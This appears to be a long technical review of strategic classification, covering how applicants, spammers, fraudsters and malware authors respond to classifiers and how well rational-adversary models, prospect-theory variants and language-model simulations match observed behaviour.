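Misreading the weights can hurt the learner as well as the applicant. Suppose a college accepts anyone for whom $0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2$ is at least 6, but applicants believe the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. They take the shortest route to the boundary implied by those weights.

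| Starting point | True score | Score the applicant believes | True score after moving | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 8) | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.2 | Rejected |
| (7, 0) | 5.6 | 4.2 | 7.5 | Accepted, after more work than necessary |

Applicants who are stronger in the less important feature stop too soon, and those who are stronger in the more important feature go too far. If most of the first group are good students and most of the second aren't, the college would be better off with rational applicants, although rational applicants are better at gaming the rule. The researchers show that this can happen even when the college knows about the bias and adjusts for it.

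Most job applicants never see a classifier's weights and have to go by what they think will score well. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) describes twelve experiments with more than 13,000 participants by Jonas Goergen and colleagues, who expected such beliefs to change how people present themselves to an AI assessor. The team also asked real candidates, 1,421 of them according to HR Dive, who they thought had assessed them and whether they had adapted to that assessor. Such studies can show that people adjust and in which direction, but not whether they adjust by the right amount, because that requires a known classifier and a known cost.

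### Adding loss aversion to the formula

If people depart from the formula in regular ways, a better formula might describe them. Lv and colleagues build one from prospect theory, a model of how people judge risky choices. Someone who changes their features from $x$ to $x'$ gets

$$U_P = w(p)\,(1-r)^{\alpha} - \kappa\, w(1-p)\, r^{\beta} - \kappa\lambda\, c(x,x')^{\beta}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of acceptance after the change, $c$ is the cost of the change, and $\lambda$ sets how much that cost matters. The reference point $r$ is the person's rough estimate of their prospects before the change, rounded to values such as 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Acceptance counts as a gain of $1-r$ and rejection as a loss of $r$, so an applicant who expected to succeed has little to gain and a lot to lose. The loss-aversion factor $\kappa$, 2.25 by default, multiplies both the loss from rejection and the cost of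 the change. The exponents $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.7$ make large gains and losses count less than proportionally.

The function $w$ distorts probabilities. At the default setting, a 5% chance counts as about 11%, and an 80% chance as about 68%.

The threshold example, where passing is worth 1 and each unit of change costs 0.2, shows what the first two ingredients do. There the outcome is certain, so $w$ has no effect. With $\lambda = 1$ and the default values, the formula gives these limits:

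| Adversary | Farthest move worth making |
|---|---|
| Rational | 5 units |
| Expects to fail ($r = 0$) | 1.6 units |
| Has some hope ($r = 0.4$) | 3.8 units |
| Expects to pass ($r = 0.8$) | 4.8 units |

The sender of the item at 12, who needs to move it by 2 units, would go ahead if they had some hope of success and give up if they expected to fail. All three biased adversaries give up sooner than the rational one. In this example, the new formula therefore produces only the first of the two errors that Lv and colleagues warn about, in which the learner defends against changes that senders never make. People would change an item by more than the rational amount only if they were unsure of the outcome.

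The main tests again use simulated agents. Lv and colleagues trained one classifier to expect rational agents and another to expect agents who follow the prospect formula. On a set of credit card records, the classifier trained for rational agents was 76% accurate against rational agents and 70% against biased ones. The classifier trained for biased agents was 77% accurate against rational agents and 82% against biased ones. But the biased agents in the test followed the same kind of formula as those in training, with slightly different values of $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ (the parameter that controls $w$), so this test, like Brückner and colleagues' semi-synthetic one, can't show whether the formula is right.

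Two appendices use data that other researchers had collected on human decisions about hiring and medical treatment. For hiring, the average distance between a person's actual change and the predicted one fell from 0.297 under the rational model to 0.148 under the prospect model. For medical treatment, it fell from 0.267 to 0.181. Accuracy also rose, from 68.4% to 79.8% for hiring and from 71.9% to 78.3% for medical treatment.

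This is the best evidence in the paper, but a formula with four adjustable parameters is easier to fit to any behaviour. Lv and colleagues estimated those parameters from the same two data sets and don't mention setting aside some people's data for the test.

The estimates also look odd. In a further simulation, Lv and colleagues raised the share of rational agents, who have $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, from 20% to 60% and estimated the parameters again. Both estimates should have moved towards 1. The estimate of $\kappa$ on census records fell only from 2.20 to 2.05. The estimate of $\gamma$ moved slightly away from 1 in all four data sets. This stability is a problem for a behaviour check, although Lv and colleagues count it as a strength. If the estimates barely respond to the number of rational agents, similar estimates from human data are weak evidence of how biased people are.

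### Applicants who ask a language model

Many applicants now use AI to work out their response. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. In the 2025 cycle, most applicants submitted at least one essay that was mainly AI-generated, although the programme had explicitly banned this.

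Access to AI improved the writing, but applicants with AI-written essays were admitted less often than comparable applicants without them. In a separate experiment, admissions officers could often recognise AI writing, and they gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-generated. An applicant who knew this and cared only about admission would not have submitted an AI-written essay. But the applicants may not have known, or may have thought the hours saved were worth the risk. The judges were people, so the result may not carry over to a classifier that rewards polished prose.

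Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, tested language models as advisers in five settings where a classifier makes the decision. They simulated 1,000 agents in each setting and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 how each agent should divide its effort among the features it could change. The agents followed the advice exactly. Xie and colleagues compared the results with those from a best-response formula. The table shows the average rise in the classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1.

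| Setting | Formula | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the models' average gains are similar to or higher than the formula's, and that the formula may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for people who take such advice. This holds for hiring, law school and public assistance, but in loan approval the best of the three models achieved about a tenth of the formula's gain.

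The likely reason is that the models weren't given the decision policy. They received the agent's profile and a description of costs and rewards, and had to rely on background knowledge of lending. GPT-5 advised people to reduce their debts, use less of their available credit and earn more. The formula, which uses the classifier's weights, directed most of the effort towards taking out more real estate loans and some towards earning less, because the classifier happened to reward these changes. A sensible adviser without the weights would be unlikely to suggest them, so the gap in this setting comes from missing information and doesn't show a failure to optimise. Giving the models the weights would show how well they optimise.

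### The same average from different behaviour

Comparing only average gains can misidentify which model behaves most like the formula. In the law school results, GPT-5's gain was the closest to the formula's (0.083 against 0.081), but it divided its effort differently. The formula put 0.45 into undergraduate grades and 0.89 into the admissions test, while GPT-5 put 0.04 into grades and 1.12 into the test. GPT-4o's gain was further from the formula's, but its division of effort was much closer, at 0.35 and 0.90.

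How the response varies across applicants matters to a learner who wants to adjust for it. If every applicant raises their score by one point, raising the threshold by one point restores the original decisions. If a tenth of applicants raise their scores by ten points, the average increase is the same, but the higher threshold rejects people who didn't change their scores and still admits most of those who did.

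Xie and colleagues looked at individual effort and found that the models usually spread it more evenly across features than the formula did, with more variation between agents. In hiring, for example, the formula assigned nearly all effort to computer skills, while the models also recommended more education. The survey participants similarly preferred to spread out their ten hours.

Some of the extra variety comes from the choice of formula. With a linear classifier, this formula assigns all 1,000 agents exactly the same effort, as in the credit simulator of Perdomo and colleagues, so any adviser that uses the profiles will look varied by comparison.

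The formula isn't a best response to the payoff in the prompts, either. Xie and colleagues told the models that an agent's payoff is the rise in its probability of success minus a cost of half the square of its effort. The formula uses the same cost but rescales the classifier's slope, which overstates the reward for effort. The efforts it prescribes cost about 0.5 in every setting, while the largest average gain is 0.273. Under the prompts' payoff, agents who follow the formula lose between 0.23 and 0.48 on average. They would do better to make no effort, so the formula fails a deviation check.

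Much of the models' advice also costs more than it gains, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. But the models' ranking by score can be the reverse of their ranking by payoff. In hiring, GPT-4.1 had the smallest gain, 0.160, yet its average effort would have cost only about 0.11, so its advice may have served the agents best.

### Language models in place of people

The agents in that study only took a language model's advice. Other researchers use language models to simulate the people themselves, which is cheaper than paying participants and could give classification studies an adversary whose behaviour isn't set by a formula. The following comparisons between simulated and human behaviour don't involve classifiers, but they show what such a study would have to check.

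*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) runs GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 through laboratory experiments that people had already done. Its title suggests that a model can predict the average effect of a treatment without reproducing the spread of individual human answers. For a classifier, that spread determines how many people end up on each side of the boundary. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) takes a more demanding approach, fitting a model of decision-making separately to people's and language models' choices in a repeated game and comparing the fitted models.

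Language models imitate people less well in repeated play than on a first move. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared Gemini, Claude, Mistral, ChatGPT, Qwen and Grok with human participants in a geopolitical simulation. In the first round, the models' agreement with the human choices ranged from about 0.25 to 0.54, with Gemini and Claude the closest. In the second round, it fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. A simulated spammer that behaves like real spammers at first may therefore stop doing so once the filter has reacted.

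In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) found that GPT-4o didn't accurately simulate the behaviour of 30 people, even in a task with no opponent. They point to hints of bias and a lack of depth in its writing and judgement.

Results for one model may not hold for another. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) cites studies in which models differed in their strategic dispositions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes an experiment that gave several models the same descriptions of people. The models' answers differed significantly, and only one model showed the expected pattern of economists being less influenced than laypeople by how a question was framed. A simulated applicant's behavior therefore depends partly on the chosen model, much as the behavior of Geary and colleagues' simulated borrowers depended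 on the solver.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tries to control this by giving language models equations from cognitive science that describe how people make decisions, or by training them to follow those equations. That would let a researcher simulate a spammer who has a chosen bias and writes whole messages. Earlier simulations only changed a list of word features. The researcher would still need data from real spammers to choose the bias.

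## When the assumed costs, knowledge or features are wrong

When a test uses the same payoff function to generate an attack and to judge it, the test can detect a bug or a weak search, but not a wrong cost. Suppose a programmer gives a simulated spammer a cost of 0.2 per unit of change, then uses that same cost to judge whether the spammer's moves were the best ones. If the code works, the moves will pass, even if the real cost is 0.02 or 2. The semi-synthetic test by Brückner and colleagues had this weakness.

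Recorded data only partly solve the problem, since two different payoffs can predict the same change. Suppose a filter blocks any message with more than 10 links, and passing is worth 1 to the sender. One researcher believes that each removed link costs 0.2. Another believes that removing $d$ links costs $d^2/25$, because the first few are easy to do without. Both predict that senders with 11 to 14 links will cut them to 10, and that senders with 16 or more will do nothing. (At 15 links, the cost equals the gain under both formulas.)

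The provider then switches to a filter that blocks any message with more than 20 links and sales phrases combined. Removing a phrase costs the same as removing a link. A sender's message has 13 of each.

| Filter | What the sender must remove | Cost at 0.2 each | Cost at $d^2/25$ for each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 links | 3 links | 0.6, so the sender edits | 0.36, so the sender edits |
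| Total of at most 20 | 6 items, such as 3 links and 3 phrases | 1.2, so the sender gives up | 0.72, so the sender edits |

Even with years of data from the first filter, the researchers couldn't determine which of them was right. A learner who chose the first formula would design the second filter for senders who remove at most 4 items, but would face senders who remove 6.

### Free lies and $500 lies

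Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues set costs by reasoning about how a lender checks its applicants. They used loan records that they downloaded in February 2010 from Lending Club, an online lender. The company reliably checked only what appeared in credit reports. It sometimes asked for proof of employment and never checked home ownership. The researchers therefore set the penalty for lying about unverified attributes to zero.

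A naive Bayes classifier classified 89.95% of the original 5,850 records correctly. When the simulated borrowers could change all 15 attributes for free, accuracy fell to about 61.5%. In a third version, each one-level improvement in five credit-report attributes, such as the credit score range, cost \$500, and accuracy was 72.28%. Penalties of \$300, \$400 and \$600 gave similar results. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues concluded that the lender needn't prepare for the worst case, because the adversary can't afford extreme changes.

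Their numbers don't support that explanation. The program chose the changes to each attribute separately, each time counting the average requested loan, \$8,978.80, as the gain from passing. With ten levels per attribute, the largest change is nine levels, which costs \$4,500 at \$500 a level and \$5,400 at \$600. Both are well below the gain, so there was little reason for the results to differ between \$300 and \$600. The penalty would have to reach about \$1,000 a level before the largest change cost more than the gain.

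The simulated borrowers may also have spent too much. Raising three attributes by six levels each costs a borrower \$9,000 in penalties but brings only one loan. Because the program credited the full loan to every attribute, it could select all three changes. The 72.28% accuracy was therefore not measured against a best response to the stated payoff.

The bad class was partly simulated too. Few borrowers had defaulted or were more than 30 days late, so Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues added to them applications that the lender had removed, often because of missing paperwork. To make these applications look risky, they lowered the credit score by three ranges, divided income by three, and tripled two measures of debt. The initial accuracy of 89.95% partly reflects how easily a classifier can detect those changes. The study doesn't show whether any applicant lied or what a lie would have cost.

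### Paying people to reveal their costs

An experiment can measure costs by paying people to change their behaviour and recording how much they change it. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) did this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as lending apps do to estimate credit risk. In some weeks the app paid them for one behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text they sent.

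The model's assumed cost of changing a behaviour by $d$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha d^2$. Someone who earns $\beta$ for each extra action should then add $\beta/\alpha$ actions, so the response to a known reward gives an estimate of $\alpha$. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. Manipulation was also 2.5 times easier for people at the 90th percentile than for those at the 10th.

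In the last stage, the app paid people based on whether their phone use looked like that of a certain kind of person, such as a high earner. One decision rule ignored manipulation, and the other, the robust rule, accounted for its measured costs. Only some participants saw the formula. This design avoids the circularity because the costs were measured on one set of tasks and the rules were tested on another.

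The table also compares the responses that the measured costs imply under the ordinary income rule with the average changes in behaviour among people who saw a formula for income.

| Behaviour | Reward per action | Measured $\alpha$ | Predicted change | Observed change (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.625¢ | 0.591 | +1.1 | +11.8 (9.1) |
| Outgoing texts | −0.395¢ | 0.035 | −11.3 | −15.7 (15.0) |
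| Incoming texts | 0.065¢ | 0.038 | +1.7 | −11.9 (18.8) |

The data are compatible with all three predictions, but also with no change. The observed averages also seem to include people who saw the robust rule, which rewarded slightly different behaviour. The experiment was too small to check the formula for each behaviour separately.

It says more about the decision rules. These are typical errors in dollars per weekly payment, where a payment averaged about \$3:

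| Test | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income, formula shown, predicted | 4.66 | 3.83 |
| Income, formula shown, observed | 3.87 | 3.66 |
| Three characteristics, formula shown, predicted | 4.34 | 3.85 |
| Three characteristics, formula shown, observed | 4.93 | 4.31 |
| Three characteristics, formula hidden, observed | 4.00 | 3.80 |

The model correctly predicted that the robust rule would do better once people saw the formula, but it was less accurate about how much better. The advantage was \$0.21 for income, compared with a predicted \$0.83, and \$0.62 for the three characteristics together (income, intelligence and phone activity), compared with a predicted \$0.49. The robust rule also did \$0.20 better when people couldn't see the formula and so couldn't respond to its details. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that its smaller weights may explain this. Perhaps a third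 of the \$0.62 therefore doesn't come from anticipating manipulation.

They also simulated what happens when the learner gets the costs wrong, in an example they chose because standard methods fail badly in it. Once people responded, a rule that ignored manipulation had a squared error of 3,961, while the robust rule with the correct costs had an error of 1.9. When the learner assumed that manipulation cost twice as much as it did, and also ignored how changing one behaviour affects the cost of changing another, the robust rule's error was 10.8. Two rounds of retraining reduced it to 2.5. In this example, even a rough estimate of the costs prevented most of the error caused by ignoring manipulation.

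The revised paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), compares experiments like this with a less expensive method, asking people about costs. Answers to hypothetical questions put the cost of manipulating outgoing texts about 100 times too high and that of outgoing calls about 11 times too high. Calls were 14 times as costly to manipulate as texts in the experiment, but only 1.4 times as costly according to the survey.

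A decision rule based on the survey achieved about 80% of the predicted improvement for income (an error of \$3.64, compared with \$3.88 for the ordinary rule and \$3.59 for the rule based on experimental costs). For intelligence, neither set of costs helped much. But these errors are predictions from a model that uses the experimental costs, which favors the rule built on the same costs. Testing how well the survey-based rule works would require paying people according to it.

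### Replacing a known payoff with a belief

Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, state the usual assumption openly, which is that the learner knows the adversary's payoff function. They test their solvers on a small game that shows how much can depend on this. In its one-dimensional version, the learner chooses a number $w$, the adversary sees it and replies with $b$, and the payoffs are

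$$u_L = -7w - b^2, \qquad u_A = -3(b-w)^2.$$

The adversary's best response is to copy the learner, $b = w$. The learner therefore maximises $-7w - w^2$, chooses $w = -3.5$ and expects a payoff of 12.25.

If the real adversary prefers $b = 2w$, the learner's program still converges on −3.5 from any starting point, and the result still passes every deviation check that uses the assumed payoff. But the learner now gets $24.5 - 49 = -24.5$.

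A learner unsure of the adversary's payoff can assign probabilities to several possible payoffs. Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua helped to develop, does this from the learner's side. The learner draws a payoff function from its beliefs, works out what an adversary with that payoff would do, and repeats this many times. It then chooses the action that gives it the highest average payoff against the simulated replies. In the small game, a learner who considers $b = w$ and $b = 2w$ equally likely maximises $-7w - 2.5w^2$ and chooses −1.4.

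| What the learner believes | Its choice of $w$ | Payoff if $b = w$ | Payoff if $b = 2w$ | Payoff if $b = 4w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b = w$ | −3.5 | 12.25 | −24.5 | −171.5 |
| $b = 2w$ | −0.875 | 5.36 | 3.06 | −6.13 |
| Either, with equal probability | −1.4 | 7.84 | 1.96 | −21.56 |

With the mixed belief, the learner accepts somewhat less than the best outcome to avoid the worst one. This works well as long as the truth is one of the two possibilities, but it offers little protection against an adversary the learner never considered.

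A Bayesian game describes the same uncertainty but solves for both players' strategies. Each possible payoff function defines a "type" of adversary. Every type plays a best response, and the learner maximizes its average payoff across the types. Bayesian games normally assume that both players know the probability of each type, but adversarial risk analysis drops this assumption. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Grosshans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) applies the idea to adversarial learning, with a learner that has only a prior distribution over the adversary's goals.

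Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, extend the detection game of Dritsoula and colleagues to a learner that knows what each attacker type gains from each attack, and how common each type is, but not which type it faces. In one simulation, attacks are numbered from 0 to 100. One type prefers high numbers and the other prefers low ones. Normal users cluster around 20, which makes the second type somewhat harder to detect.

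When the second type made up only 5% of adversaries, it could use more rewarding attacks than when it made up half, because the learner had less reason to look for it. The learner's belief about the proportions was correct both times, so the simulation doesn't show how much a wrong belief would increase the learner's losses. We can estimate this roughly because the learner's strategy limits what each type can gain. Suppose it limits the common type to 10 and the rare type to 60. At a ratio of 95 to 5, the average loss to attacks is 12.5. If the two types are in fact equally common, the average loss is 35.

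Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the learner can estimate how common each type of adversary is from labelled data, so a wrong assumption about these frequencies can be corrected. The learner still needs a complete list of the types and the payoffs of each, and labelled attacks don't directly reveal what the adversary wanted.

Roussillon and Loiseau also apply the model to 284,807 European card payments from September 2013, about 490 of them fraudulent. The data include the amounts of the real frauds, so they could have done a simple check of whether real fraudsters behave as the model predicts. Instead, they replace every real fraud with a simulated one that follows the model, because they want to illustrate the equilibrium.

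### Changes that would break the file

Most simulated adversaries change a list of numbers rather than a program that must still work afterwards, so a simulation can allow changes that no malware author could make. Suppose a malicious PDF attacks the reader's computer through a script, and a detector has a feature for whether a file contains one. A simulated adversary can set that feature to 0 for a small penalty. A learner that trains against this adversary will rely less on that feature, even though the real attacker can't remove the script without making the file harmless.

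A simulation can just as easily overestimate the cost of an attack. An attacker who can hide a malicious file inside a large harmless one may change hundreds of features at once with little work. A simulation that assigns a cost to every changed feature will treat this attack as too costly.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters for PDF malware in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. They trained detectors against changes to abstract features, then attacked them with malicious files that still worked. The training was effective for detectors that examine a file's content but did little for those that examine its structure. Results improved for both kinds when the simulated adversary couldn't alter the features that an attacker can't change without disabling the malware. Training against abstract changes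 also protected against a wider variety of real attacks than training against one particular real attack did.

Later results are also mixed. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, require that an attacker have the tools to make the change, that the program keep its function and look plausible, and that the change survive any cleaning of the file before classification. They built Android malware that met these conditions and still evaded a detector designed to resist manipulation. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) compared training on realistic and unrealistic changes for text, botnets and malware. Unrealistic changes worked as well as realistic ones in some cases and helped little in others.

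An abstract adversary that can change any feature value isn't necessarily stronger than a real one. The safest test is to turn a sample of the simulated attacks into real files and run them.

### What a smooth distribution rules out

One check of the rational model doesn't require choosing a particular cost function. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows that rational agents who respond to a known accept-or-reject rule produce the spike and the gap from the threshold example under every continuous cost that grows with distance. If the distribution has clearly shifted but is smooth, fully informed rational agents can't have produced it under any such cost.

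Giving people different costs doesn't remove the spike at the boundary or the gap just short of it, because costs affect who moves but not where they stop. Letting people choose a nearly best response spreads out the spike but leaves the gap, since stopping just short of the boundary still has a cost but doesn't change how the person is classified.

Real data often lack these marks. American credit scores from 2003 show no jump at 620, a common cutoff for cheaper loans, and restaurant ratings on Yelp show none at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. Scores on New York's school exams did jump at the pass mark, but the teachers who graded them were responsible, and the jump disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. The teachers knew the cutoff and could set a score precisely, while students, borrowers and restaurants have much less control over their scores.

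The credit score example is weaker than the exam one. As Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, lenders use different cutoffs and look at other information too, which would blur any spike. The distribution would also be smooth if hardly anyone had tried to change their score. To rule out the rational model, a researcher needs evidence that people did respond.

### A few senders who never edit

Jagadeesan and colleagues also found that the model's stable points depend on everyone being rational. In the threshold example, rational senders facing a threshold of 5 move all the legitimate items between 5 and 10 down to 5. This leaves that range empty, so retraining on these data gives no reason to change the threshold.

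Suppose one sender in a hundred never edits anything, so the filter blocks their legitimate messages between 5 and 10. Nobody else is in that range, so the learner can raise the threshold to 10 and let these messages through without admitting any spam in the existing data. But then the spammers between 10 and 15 move to 10, and the learner has to tighten the filter again.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, in a one-feature game of this kind, no stable threshold exists if some but not all agents, chosen at random, never change their feature. Retraining then swings between the best threshold for unmanipulated data and a stricter one. In their simulation with 100,000 agents, retraining settled when every agent was rational but swung widely when only a tiny share was not. A convergence check on a purely rational population can therefore pass because the population is unrealistic.

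The proposed alternative, noisy response, has each agent play a best response to $\theta + \xi$, where $\theta$ is the true threshold and $\xi$ is a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the true threshold is 10 and an item starts at 12. A sender who believes the threshold is 9 moves the item to 9 and passes, but edits more than necessary. A sender who believes it's 11 moves the item to 11, at a cost of 0.2, and gets blocked. In both cases, the editing cost is no more than the value of passing.

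Because the errors differ between agents, the spike and the gap disappear. Two thresholds $\delta$ apart produce distributions whose total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, is at most $\delta/(2\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, moving the threshold by 0.1 changes the probability of any event by at most 10 percentage points. This smoothness guarantees at least a locally stable threshold, even if some agents never move. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the bound becomes useless and the jumps return.

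The model is a reasonable fix, but little data supports it so far. Jagadeesan and colleagues chose it for its mathematical properties and because it roughly resembles recorded distributions, but they didn't fit it to any. They cite the Kenyan experiment as evidence that people respond noisily even when they know the rule. That experiment paid people for each additional action, so there was no boundary for them to miss, and its wide standard errors may partly reflect ordinary variation in phone use. The model's random errors also average out to zero, so it can't represent people who all misjudge a rule in the same direction, as many did in the survey about college applications.

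### Rationality as a cautious bound

Researchers who doubt that spammers are rational may still want to keep the rational model as a worst case, because against a fixed classifier, no adversary with the same payoff function, knowledge and possible changes can get a higher payoff than a rational one.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a similar result for the learner's choice of threshold. They consider all agents who never spend more than acceptance is worth and who never lose acceptance when the rule becomes more lenient. Under mild conditions in the one-feature game, the optimal threshold for rational agents is the strictest for any population in this class. A learner who plans for rational agents therefore won't be too lenient with less capable ones.

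But a strict threshold has drawbacks, including for legitimate senders. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure these with the social burden, the average cost to qualified people of being accepted. With a threshold of 5 and legitimate items spread evenly from 0 to 10, half of the legitimate senders must edit, at an average cost of 0.5, so the burden is 0.25 per legitimate item. With a threshold of 10 it's zero. The rational model maximises this burden within their class of agents, and they consider this a reason not to use it when other models are equally plausible.

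The strictest threshold also doesn't give an upper limit on the learner's errors. Suppose all items are spread evenly from 0 to 20, and those above 10 are spam. If everyone is rational, a threshold of 5 sorts every item correctly. If 20% of senders never edit, it blocks 5% of all items by mistake. The rational population was the learner's best case. (A threshold of 5 is still much better than one of 10, which would let through spam equal to 20% of all items.)

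Senders who overspend cause a different error. If they would pay up to 1.4 for something worth 1, they can move items by 7 units, so spam between 10 and 12 gets past the threshold of 5. That is another 10% of items if every sender behaves this way. The theorem doesn't cover such senders, though the low-valuation bidders in Nisan and Noti's experiment behaved much like them.

A bound is also only as reliable as the costs and possible changes it assumes. A rational adversary given the survey's cost for changing texts would manipulate them far less than ordinary Kenyans did. A filter that relies on its opponent being rational can also fail against a careless one. For example, the adapted filter of Dalvi and colleagues let undisguised spam through.

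The defence works best when the learner's loss is the same quantity that the simulated adversary maximises. In the card fraud game of Roussillon and Loiseau, a successful fraud costs the bank the amount of the payment, $A$. The bank flags each payment with probability

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{G}{A}\right),$$

so its expected loss from a fraud is $A$ or $G$, whichever is smaller. In their most cautious version, the bank flags about 90% of €700 payments, which corresponds to a $G$ of about €70. A fraudster who charges €700 costs the bank €70 on average, and so does one who charges €100. This is true whether the fraudster is calculating, careless or badly informed, because nothing in the limit depends on why they chose the amount.

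It does depend on the number of payments, which the model holds fixed. The bank never flags a payment of €70, so a fraudster who makes ten of them takes the full €700.
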